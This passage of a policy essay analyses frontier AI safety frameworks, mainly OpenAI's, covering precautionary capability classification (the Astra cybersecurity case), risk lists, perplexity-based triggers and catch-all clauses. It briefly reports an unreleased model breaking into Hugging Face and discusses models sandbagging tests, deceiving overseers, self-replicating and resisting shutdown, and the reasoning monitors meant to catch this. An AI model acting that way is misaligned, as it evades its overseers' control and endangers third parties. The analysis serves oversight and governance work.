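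A later draft of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* also gives test intervals. The developer runs light tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each stage of later training, and before giving a model new tools. It fully assesses its most capable models on the market at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a stronger model is less than a month away, or the model is as safe as one already assessed. METR wrote the draft to fit legal requirements and does not believe it would reduce risks to an acceptable level.

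### Precautionary classification

In 2025, several developers applied the safeguards tied to a capability threshold without confirming that their models had reached it. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 in May and OpenAI for ChatGPT agent in July. METR notes that both companies decided their models might have reached the biological threshold. Google DeepMind did the same with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

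METR's template extends these decisions to other companies' models. It treats any model with similar scores on biology tests as having reached the same tier, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study of how much models help people, suggests otherwise. This is practical for a developer that cannot afford its own study, but it also means that one company's caution can spread through the industry before anyone has checked whether it was necessary.

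OpenAI extended the practice to cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in that category. Astra followed six months later, and the stakes were greater because the threshold was Critical.

After a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability. It announced this the next day, along with immediate changes. Staff had to work with Astra in isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools, and OpenAI paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. Automated monitors began to read Astra's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, including during training, and could call in security staff to interrupt it. Eleven days later, many of the paused projects were still waiting for a secure environment.

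Meanwhile, in further OpenAI testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system.

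On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. One of the two ways to meet it is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The announcement describes one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had unpublished evidence, but on the published evidence, generalising from two systems to "many" required judgement.

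A developer that waited for that conclusion would have introduced its controls 25 days later. The Hugging Face break-in also prompted some of the tightening, so the precautionary classification explains only part of it. Still, the Astra case shows that a developer can act on doubt about its highest threshold, despite considerable downsides, and that the doubt can turn out to be justified.

### Safeguards for the next tier

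A margin gives engineers time to build safeguards, but the three months in the example are enough only if someone has already decided what those safeguards are. Otherwise the developer must use part of the margin to decide.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework describes standards for High models in an appendix. For Critical models, it only requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified such standards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. But on 18 August 2026, 11 days after learning that Astra might be Critical, it still described the update as future work.

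The announcement of 1 September required that safeguards for a Critical model in cybersecurity robustly prevent malicious users from developing attacks on hardened systems, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests where attackers tried to get round its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, it did not state what refusal rate a Critical model must reach, so outsiders can see that Astra improved on its predecessor but cannot tell whether 91.5% is enough.

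It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed the instruction to halt. It paused some training for two weeks and held its largest planned run for longer, but it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, and declared Astra Critical four days later. This is consistent with the framework if those requirements count as safeguards that meet a Critical standard. No such standard had been written down beforehand, so OpenAI had to judge its work against requirements it had just drawn up.

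Even a written standard may be too vague to help much. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the High standard for misuse, which is that safeguards should "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The same wording could apply to any level of capability, so engineers can't use it to work out what to build for High.

Other developers had similar gaps. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, it had promised in its policy to develop ASL-4 but had published only preliminary sketches of what that level might involve. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had two levels for a model's ability to undermine human control. The safeguard for the first level was automated monitoring of the model's reasoning. The second level began when that monitoring was no longer adequate, and Collman and colleagues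 found no other safeguard proposed for it.

METR's template requires the developer to always define at least one tier beyond what its models can do now and describe the safeguards for it. A company whose model reaches the first biological tier therefore has to write a second. The template leaves the details of that tier to the developer, and METR warns that the safeguards listed in the template may not be sufficient.

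In late 2026, OpenAI began to argue that the whole industry should settle safeguards in advance. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on 22 November for developers to agree on the monitoring improvements needed before crossing each threshold. Eight days later, OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Developers would then specify safeguards before reaching a capability, the order that the April 2025 framework had promised and that Astra disrupted. This is still only a proposal, and it depends on competitors agreeing to it.

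### The cost of false alarms

With a wide margin, developers will sometimes restrict models that are not dangerous. Astra shows how much of a burden restrictions can be, although it was not a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computation as the work it monitored. It also warned that safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and tasks unrelated to security. A company that accepts these burdens alone may fall behind its rivals, which is one of OpenAI's reasons for wanting common standards.

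Safeguards are worth adding if they cost less than the expected damage they would prevent, which is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, times the chance that an unprotected model above the threshold would cause a catastrophe, times the cost of that catastrophe. Suppose that safeguards cost $1 billion and would prevent a $200 billion catastrophe, which an unprotected model above the threshold has a 5% chance of causing. The developer should then add them if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the model has crossed. If the chance of catastrophe is only 1%, that figure rises to 50%. With a harm this large, it is hard to justify either waiting until a crossing is nearly certain or acting on the slightest doubt.

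False alarms can also weaken trust in the thresholds. If developers treat one model after another as dangerous and nothing happens, staff and governments may stop taking the classification seriously. The obvious example is the biological classifications of 2025. A laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues that summer found no significant benefit to novices from using AI models. The trial was too small to settle whether the models help, but its result gives critics a reason to ask whether the safeguards tied to those classifications were needed.

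The best answer is to make precautionary classifications provisional, because one that is never revisited is more burdensome and less informative. METR's template already names the kind of laboratory study that could overturn such a classification. A developer can also publish the measured result next to the classification, so that readers can distinguish what it measured from what it could not rule out. OpenAI made this distinction with Astra, first reporting that it could not rule out Critical capability and later explaining why it thought the model had reached it.

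### Whether anyone knows the bounds

Collman and colleagues object more fundamentally that AI developers do not know the limits of what they are building, whereas engineers can estimate the most people a failed bridge could kill. A framework that relies on seeing a warning before a model becomes dangerous therefore depends on knowledge that nobody has. No one knows how often to test models to catch every important change, and a rule that requires testing at each doubling of computation could miss a capability that appears after a 1.5-fold increase. Tests are also least reliable after a leap in ability, because a highly capable model is more likely to be able to sandbag.

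A paper reviewing five safety frameworks recommends that developers estimate the total risk they are creating, how often their tests miss a danger, and how much risk they are willing to accept. It also recommends that a developer stop if it cannot justify the result. None of the five frameworks provides for such estimates.

Part of the criticism is out of date. Collman and colleagues reviewed OpenAI's 2023 framework, and the 2025 version explicitly treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. The EU Code now also requires margins for weak elicitation. But neither document quantifies the uncertainty that determines how large a margin should be.

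A developer can also set a margin without knowing the bounds exactly, by using a range. Suppose the developer in the example has a best guess of 2 for the elicitation factor but sees a one in ten chance that it is above 8. To cover the other nine-tenths of the range, it has to use 8, which lowers the trigger from 4.2 hours to about one hour. If it is also unsure how fast capability grows, the trigger falls further. With enough uncertainty, the trigger falls below the capability level of every model the developer has, and under this calculation the developer should act now, whatever the latest test shows.

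That is close to what Collman and colleagues recommend, so the calculation does not refute them. The disagreement is about how wide the range should be. Those who expect capability to keep growing at a fairly steady rate can justify a finite margin and regular tests. But no trigger is low enough to give warning of a sudden jump from well below the threshold to well above it, so developers who expect such jumps cannot justify relying on a margin and tests. They need safeguards that do not wait for a test result.

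Pachocki said that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what it could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all tests involving tools, for every model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. A low score no longer exempts a model in this group from monitoring, but the rule still depends on OpenAI's judgement of which models belong in the group.

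## Risks outside a framework's listed categories

A safety margin cannot help with a danger that isn't on the developer's list, because nobody has set a trigger for it. The developer must either notice the omission in time or have safeguards that apply even when the risk hasn't been named.

### How a risk gets onto the list

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has five tests, based partly on Meta's criteria, for deciding whether to track a category of risk. Each test excludes some risks. Staff use internal research and advice from academics, specialists, industry bodies and the US government to judge whether a capability creates a real risk of severe harm.

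| Test | Example that passes | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A harm that has never happened, if staff can trace how AI would cause it | A danger whose causes nobody can trace yet |
| Measurable | A capability that testers can measure or could build a test for | A capability that nobody knows how to test |
| Severe | An attack that kills thousands | An attack that kills 500 and does limited economic damage |
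| Net new | A known weapon that novices could not make with the tools of 2021 | A harm that the same people could already cause at the same scale and cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | A sudden disaster, or a slow one that nobody can reverse | A slow harm that society could feasibly correct |

The "net new" test is more lenient than its name suggests, because a harm counts as new if AI changes its scale, its cost or who can cause it. The result therefore depends on how staff describe the harm. For example, election interference was possible in 2021, but one person could not have done it in forty languages for $100.

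The measurability test excludes some dangers that pass the other four. Suppose many electricity companies now rely on Larch for advice, and its developer worries that in an unusual emergency, thousands of copies could make the same mistake at once and black out a continent. The path to harm is clear, the damage would be immediate and enormous, and no such adviser existed in 2021. But testers can only check how a few copies respond to emergencies they have thought of, so they would learn little about how thousands would behave together in an unforeseen one. The developer would therefore not track this risk.

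The test makes sense because a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. But the least understood dangers are also the hardest to measure.

A company can stop tracking a risk under its framework and still keep some safeguards against it. OpenAI, for example, stopped tracking nuclear and radiological capabilities in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, which are a reason to think the risk is lower and not just harder to measure. OpenAI still builds safeguards against requests for help with weapons and tests whether its models refuse them.

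OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in the same revision. It said that persuasion risks did not meet its criteria and that many needed society-wide solutions, but it did not specify which criterion they failed. It continued to prohibit political manipulation and investigate influence operations, but the framework no longer had a persuasion threshold that could delay a model's release.

### Research categories

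OpenAI puts some of the excluded risks in research categories. These cover capabilities that it cannot yet measure rigorously, and capabilities that do no direct harm but could defeat its safeguards. For each category, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, work on better tests and share summaries of its findings "where feasible". The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and decides whether to recommend changes to the framework.

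Research categories have no High or Critical thresholds, but they can still affect what OpenAI does. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. If a model with this ability is also High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against the model itself causing harm. Another research category is undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or systems that oversee the model. If a High or Critical model can do this, OpenAI's case for its safeguards has to account for it.

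The planned response is weaker for autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. OpenAI would make this a tracked category but would then still have to set thresholds and safeguards, and by then the model might already have the ability. OpenAI had a similar problem with Astra, when it had to write requirements for a Critical model after finding that it might have one.

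### How the lists differ

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a different list from the Preparedness Framework.

| Risk | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Three risk tiers |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Three risk tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Listed, but the tiers above the lowest describe only biological and chemical threats |
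| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| Other loss of control | Spread over several research categories | Three risk tiers, which OpenAI calls exploratory |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework | Listed, but without tiers |

Manipulation has therefore returned to one of OpenAI's lists, but without a threshold. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories, but is still developing a way to assess manipulation. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than tests beforehand, because many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, arise from how people use a model. This argument is reasonable, but relying on monitoring means OpenAI would find much of the harm only after it had begun.

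Other developers' frameworks covered different risks in 2025. Meta's February framework covered cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but not manipulation or loss of control. Anthropic's March policy set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, but not for manipulation. Google DeepMind already had capability levels for models that undermine human control, and it added manipulation to its framework in September. The same model could therefore require new safeguards at one company but not at another.

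The EU's Code of Practice narrows these differences by requiring every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories must also look for other risks by compiling a list of possible harms to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, drawing on sources that include incidents and near misses. They then analyse these harms and decide which count as systemic risks of the model.

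OpenAI's process for this draws on its own research, outside experts and government guidance. However, the four categories in its public framework are the four that the Code already requires. OpenAI may have considered others and rejected them for good reasons, but the framework does not name any, so readers cannot tell how widely OpenAI searched.

### Three kinds of surprise

A framework's list of risks can miss a new risk domain, a new route to a listed harm, or a listed harm at a stage the framework does not cover, and each gap needs a different remedy.

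The closest recent example of a new domain is mathematics, although it involved a new capability, not a catastrophe. *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when, after an upgrade, they began to answer long-standing questions one after another. OpenAI noticed the jump because it was already testing its models on these problems. It could have missed a similar jump in a field where it had no tests, and that jump might have been dangerous.

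A new route to harm can bypass safeguards even when the developer has listed that harm and measured the capability correctly. One such route may be distillation, which is training a second model on a stronger model's answers. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity, to a small group of vetted customers. At the time it reported growing attempts at misuse, including by groups trying to distill its models (CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). A group that succeeded could obtain some of a model's abilities without its safeguards, and without stealing the weights or making an obviously harmful request. OpenAI reported attempts but did not establish that anyone had caused severe harm this way.

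The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is an example of a risk arising at a stage of development that a framework did not cover. OpenAI's April 2025 framework listed cyberattack as a risk, but it applied mainly to models the company was about to deploy. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, it required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour only for "large-scale internal deployment". The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since begun building in security and alignment safeguards earlier in development.

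The framework already had the right category, so adding another would not have fixed this problem. Running the same tests at every stage of training would still miss any danger that none of them measures.

### Ways of searching for unlisted risks

Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 developers they reviewed scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Several methods for identifying such risks exist, but they differ in what they find and when they work.

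Open-ended red-teaming can find new capabilities before release. Larch's developer would give the model to people from many fields and ask them to look for anything alarming, instead of assigning each person a listed risk. A chemist might find that Larch can design useful materials, and an economist might find that it can coordinate a group of companies to fix prices. The results depend on who takes part, how long they have and how well they draw out the model's capabilities. Red-teaming under OpenAI's April 2025 framework has the narrower purpose of helping to confirm whether a model has crossed a threshold in a tracked category.

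Threat-modelling workshops can begin before the model exists. Participants start with a harm and work backwards to the steps that could cause it, or start with a capability and ask who could misuse it. The method is well suited to finding new routes to harm because participants can ask at each step what an attacker who could not complete it might do instead. Meta's February 2025 framework provided for regular exercises of this kind with internal and outside experts. OpenAI requires staff to work out how a listed harm could occur in each planned deployment and to match safeguards to each route. Both approaches miss routes that no participant thinks of.

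Monitoring how people use a model can reveal risks that nobody imagined, because users try far more things than any group of experts. OpenAI uses automated classifiers, human review, investigations and intelligence about threats outside its services. Classifiers trained on known kinds of misuse may miss a new one, so a developer also needs to look for unusual patterns that fit no category. Monitoring is of little use before people start using the model, and the developer can no longer see how the model is used once others run it on their own computers.

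Incident reports reveal failures that monitoring missed. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework accepts reports from employees, users, regulators and the press, and calls for investigating the root cause of each incident. If Larch gave dangerously bad advice to one electricity company, a report could alert the developer to the larger danger before a continent-wide blackout. This method works best when small failures precede large ones and people report them, but it is too late if the first failure is the catastrophe.

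OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that theory alone cannot predict every future problem and that developers must test systems in the real world. Stelling and colleagues point out that some harms may be irreversible or global and leave little opportunity to learn from mistakes. Gradual release is a good way to discover problems that first appear in a mild form, but it gives much less protection against those that do not.

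Forecasting how capabilities will grow can give earlier warning, but it works better for a capability that someone already measures than for one that nobody has thought of. A developer may still be able to predict that its next model will bring surprises without knowing what they will be. This is the idea behind a general trigger, which requires a developer to act when a model becomes more powerful overall, even if nobody has identified a particular danger.

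A developer that searches for new risks also has to decide what to do about the ones it finds. OpenAI reviews its tracked categories "periodically or when we learn significant new information", but sets no deadline for adding a category or for restricting a model in the meantime. Under a rule like this, Larch's developer could discover a serious new risk in January, spend six months building a test for it, and keep selling the model the whole time. A better rule would require temporary safeguards while the developer studies the risk.

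### Training compute as a trigger

The simplest general trigger is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, so the trigger can apply at every stage and does not require anyone to elicit the model's abilities.

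However, compute is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. Better algorithms let developers get the same result with less compute. OpenAI observed in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, and the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed add capability for very little extra compute. A fixed compute limit will therefore miss a growing number of capable models, while still flagging large models that developers trained inefficiently.

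The legal limits also determine only which models the rules cover. They don't show what a model might do or what safeguards it needs. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework depends on these limits, but the company wrote its Preparedness Framework so that it could cover a model regardless of training compute.

### Perplexity as a trigger

OpenAI has proposed a trigger closer to capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published with OpenAI on 30 November, argues more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

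To calculate perplexity, a developer gives the model a text that it did not see in training. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The developer records the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, and averages the logarithms over all N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log(probability of the correct token)

A lower score means better prediction. With natural logarithms, which are usual in this field, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would score about 0.69. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this score, so the model's perplexity would be 2, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

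OpenAI measures this on a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* (2026). The table lists the scores and capabilities that The Free Press Journal reports, along with the average probability each score implies (a geometric mean, assuming natural logarithms).

| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Capability |
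|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 50% to 51% | New capabilities that Pachocki expects but cannot identify |

Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at these scores, and he thinks OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. This is the best argument for a general trigger, because the company can tell that a model is approaching a range where it expects surprises, even though it has no category for them.

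He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would need a concrete advance in monitoring to cross one, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He has not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* (2026).

### What a perplexity trigger would miss

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure of progress. He quotes a METR staff member who doubts it is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to reach 0.7, the resulting model could fall below a compute trigger but would still meet a perplexity trigger.

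The most serious weakness is that perplexity mainly measures pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of data. Pachocki himself points out in Mint's *Explained* (2026) that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. A developer could stop just short of an agreed limit and then make the model far more capable through reinforcement learning, better tools or more computation per answer.

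Pachocki replies that surprising capabilities emerge mainly from progress in pretraining. GPT-4 offers some support for this. It could already reason productively step by step, and developers later built on that ability to create modern reasoning models. A perplexity trigger might therefore have drawn attention to GPT-4's potential early on, but it would not have shown when someone would learn to exploit it. A developer would need a second trigger for gains after pretraining.

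Scores are also difficult to compare between companies, because each developer uses different training data, evaluation data and ways of dividing text into tokens. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised this objection, and that researchers at Google DeepMind noted that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. The comparison problem is more serious for a shared limit, because a developer could appear to comply by choosing text that its model predicts poorly. An outside body could reduce this problem by keeping a secret set of texts and converting every score to the same unit, such as average uncertainty per character.

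Equal improvements in the score also do not represent equal improvements in capability. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Pachocki expects the score to improve more slowly as models approach that minimum, while each small gain brings a larger increase in intelligence. If he is right, developers would need to set successive triggers closer together. A rule that required a safety review at every drop of 0.08, the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, might eventually allow several major advances between reviews.

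Perplexity on general text or code is also a poor measure of how dangerous a specialised model is. A small model trained only on genetic sequences might predict ordinary code very badly but still help someone design a pathogen. General triggers can supplement a list of risks, but they can't replace tests for dangers the developer already knows about.

### What to do when a general trigger fires

A general trigger does not identify the danger, so engineers cannot use it to decide which specific safeguards to build. Training a model to refuse requests about biological weapons does not help if the threat is to the electricity grid. The most useful responses, such as isolation, stronger security, close monitoring and a slower release, work against many risks.

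The trigger also makes it harder to judge whether those responses are justified. The calculation in the previous section requires the chance that a model is dangerous and the damage it could do, and nobody can estimate either with much confidence for an unknown risk. A developer that stops training at every new level will delay useful work, sometimes for no benefit, but waiting until it has identified the danger would defeat the purpose of the trigger.

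A graduated response would avoid the worst drawbacks of both options. When Larch crosses a general trigger, its developer could start an open-ended search for risks, bring in outside experts and monitor all use of the model inside the company. If the search finds a possible route to severe harm, or the monitoring proves unreliable, the developer could restrict the model further or stop training. The initial steps cost much less than a halt, so they are easier to justify before the developer knows what the danger is.

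Pachocki's proposal is stricter because developers would have to stop at the limit until monitoring improves. He proposes this because he thinks AI could help produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that safety research will keep up. If advances come that fast, a search that begins only when a model crosses the trigger may not finish before the next large gain in capability. A graduated response would give much of the same protection with fewer unnecessary halts if progress is slower.

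## Catch-all clauses and whether outsiders can verify them

A catch-all clause commits a developer to act on serious risks in general, including those its framework doesn't list. But nobody can specify the right safeguards for a danger they haven't identified, so these clauses usually leave the response to the developer's judgement. Suppose Larch's developer promises to "take appropriate measures against any serious risk" and then does nothing about the danger to the electricity grid. It can say that no measures were appropriate, and outsiders can't prove otherwise without knowing what the developer knew and how it decided.

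### Four clauses from OpenAI

OpenAI has several broad clauses of this kind. The first three in the table come from its Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) and the last from its Preparedness Framework (April 2025). Other developers' clauses may be tighter or looser.

| Clause | Trigger | Who decides | What must follow | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of systemic risk | A "foreseeable and material" risk of severe harm | Nobody named | No set steps for a new risk | None |
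| Limit on deployment | Remaining risk above an acceptable level | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | No deployment until further safeguards "sufficiently minimize risk" | OpenAI's written justification, if an outsider can see it |
| Update of a model's safety report (EU only) | "Reasonable grounds" to think the case for accepting the risk no longer holds | Nobody named | A new risk assessment, then an update "as appropriate", with no deadline | Internal records of what staff knew and when |
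| Review of tracked categories | Significant new information, or the passage of time | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | A review, which may change nothing | Internal records of what staff knew and when |

The definition could cover the danger to the grid, because Larch's developer has already foreseen it, but it excludes any risk that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. That is understandable in a document with legal force, since a company can hardly promise to manage a risk it cannot anticipate. But it means that the framework's broadest clause does not cover "unknown unknowns", and robustness is partly about handling those.

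The limit on deployment is the strongest of the four because it has a definite consequence. If the remaining risk is too high, whatever its source, OpenAI does not deploy the model. However, OpenAI decides how much risk is acceptable and publishes no figure for it. Two people with the same evidence about Larch could both read such a clause correctly and still disagree about whether its developer had broken it.

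In this clause, OpenAI promises to document its reasons for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which those reasons may stop being valid. This could help outsiders a great deal. Larch's developer might write that the risk to the grid is acceptable as long as fewer than 20 electricity companies use the model. If it published that condition, anyone who counted 30 companies using the model would know that the justification no longer held. OpenAI publishes details of its assessments when it launches a model, but it does not specifically commit to publishing these conditions.

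The framework's clauses on paperwork are much easier to check. For example, OpenAI promises to publish a changelog within 30 days of any material update, so a reader who notices a change can check whether the changelog appeared on time.

### A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Outsiders have struggled to verify even a more specific clause. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes a dispute over OpenAI's February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards against deception, sabotage and other misbehaviour by the model itself. The group read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring those safeguards for models with that rating.

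OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy. It believed the model lacked this ability, but had no definitive test for it, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts.

The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not be sure. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

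Anyone could read the framework and interpret it. It was much harder for outsiders to judge whether the model had long-range autonomy, because the answer depended on OpenAI's tests and on how much doubt OpenAI was willing to tolerate. OpenAI had rated the model High as a precaution. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would probably have needed the extra safeguards even under its own reading of the clause.

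The disputed clause specified a risk, a threshold and a particular type of safeguard. A catch-all clause often specifies none of these, so outsiders would find a similar dispute over an unlisted risk even harder to judge.

### Arguments for breadth and for precision

The main argument for broad wording is that any list will be incomplete. If Larch's developer promises to act only on biological weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement, its staff have no duty to act on the danger to the grid, however serious it looks. Employees who want to delay the release can't cite the framework, and their managers can truthfully say that the company has met its commitments.

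Precise rules also encourage companies to follow the wording and ignore the purpose. If a rule applies to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a developer can stop training just below that number. If it instead covers models that score above 70% on a particular test, the developer can release one that scores 69%. A general duty to prevent severe harm is harder to evade this way because it has no exact boundary.

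Discretion can also produce more caution than a rule would. OpenAI's April 2025 framework did not require safeguards when the company was merely unable to rule out that a model had reached a capability threshold, but OpenAI applied them on that basis several times. A company with good judgement and good intentions may therefore do better under a broad clause than under any rule it could have written beforehand.

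Critics of broad clauses can still point out that the public cannot tell which companies have good judgement and good intentions. Under a clause that calls for "appropriate" action, a careful company and a careless one make the same promise. If both release a model and nothing goes wrong, outsiders may never learn that only the careful one investigated the danger.

Precision also helps people inside the company. Suppose a safety researcher at Larch's developer wants to postpone a release that the sales team has already promised to customers. With a fixed rule, she only has to show that it applies, but with a vague clause, she has to persuade her managers that the risk is serious and that delay is appropriate and worth the lost sales. She may have to make the same case again before every release.

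When a frontier model poses a risk that the framework doesn't list, the company profits from the decision and other people bear most of the harm, which strengthens the argument for precise wording. The danger is also unfamiliar, which strengthens the argument for broad wording, so neither kind is adequate by itself.

### Rules, standards and incomplete contracts

Economists have studied a similar choice in law. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, lawmakers do this before anyone drives. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court does most of this work afterwards.

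A rule costs more to write, but a standard costs more each time someone has to apply it. In a simplified version of Kaplow's argument, the rule is cheaper overall when:

number of cases > (cost of writing the rule − cost of writing the standard) ÷ (cost per case under the standard − cost per case under the rule)

Suppose a precise rule for one danger takes 300 days of expert work to write, and a general clause takes 10. Judging each case takes 5 days under the rule and 40 under the general clause. The rule takes less total work once there are more than 290 ÷ 35, or about 8.3, cases. Developers test every major model for biological and cyber risks, so precise rules for those are worth the effort. A particular unlisted risk may never arise, so writing a detailed rule for every conceivable danger would waste a lot of work.

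This calculation favours broad clauses for unforeseen risks, but it leaves out who applies them. In Kaplow's account, a court or regulator decides afterwards what "excessive" meant, and drivers slow down because they expect that decision. In most safety frameworks, the developer decides what "acceptable" means and whether it has complied. Without an independent judge, a broad clause gives the developer discretion but little reason to fear a ruling against it. Even an independent ruling may come too late if the first breach causes a catastrophe.

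The theory of incomplete contracts starts from the fact that no contract can provide for every event. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), and later Hart and John Moore (1990), argued that what matters is therefore who has the right to decide in cases the contract doesn't cover. Economists call this right residual control. A safety framework is not usually a contract, but it has the same kind of gaps, and the developer normally decides what happens in those cases.

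That arrangement makes sense because the developer knows the most about its model and can act fastest. But the developer earns money from releasing the model, while the people who might be harmed have no say. One solution is to leave the technical decision with the developer but limit its control over the surrounding process, such as whether to investigate, how long to take and who sees the result.

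Economists who study contracts also distinguish between what the parties can observe and what a court can verify. Staff at Larch's developer may all know that the model is too dangerous, but a court would find it hard to establish what level of risk was "acceptable". It could easily establish whether the company completed an assessment by 18 January and whether a particular executive signed it. A framework can therefore leave open what the company should decide and still set a procedure that a court can check.

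### Combining a broad trigger with fixed duties

The EU's data protection law already works partly this way. When a company discovers a breach of personal data, it must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also keep a record of every breach so the regulator can check its decisions. Lawmakers could set the deadline without predicting how each breach would happen.

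OpenAI's clause on updating safety reports could be improved in the same way. Its scope is already broad, since anything that undermines the case for accepting a model's risks can trigger it. But it sets no deadline for the assessment, names no decision-maker and places no restriction on the model in the meantime. As a backstop, OpenAI separately decides every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models, but this could still leave a new danger unaddressed for months.

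A rewritten clause could read as follows. The roles are real ones at OpenAI, but the deadlines are illustrative.

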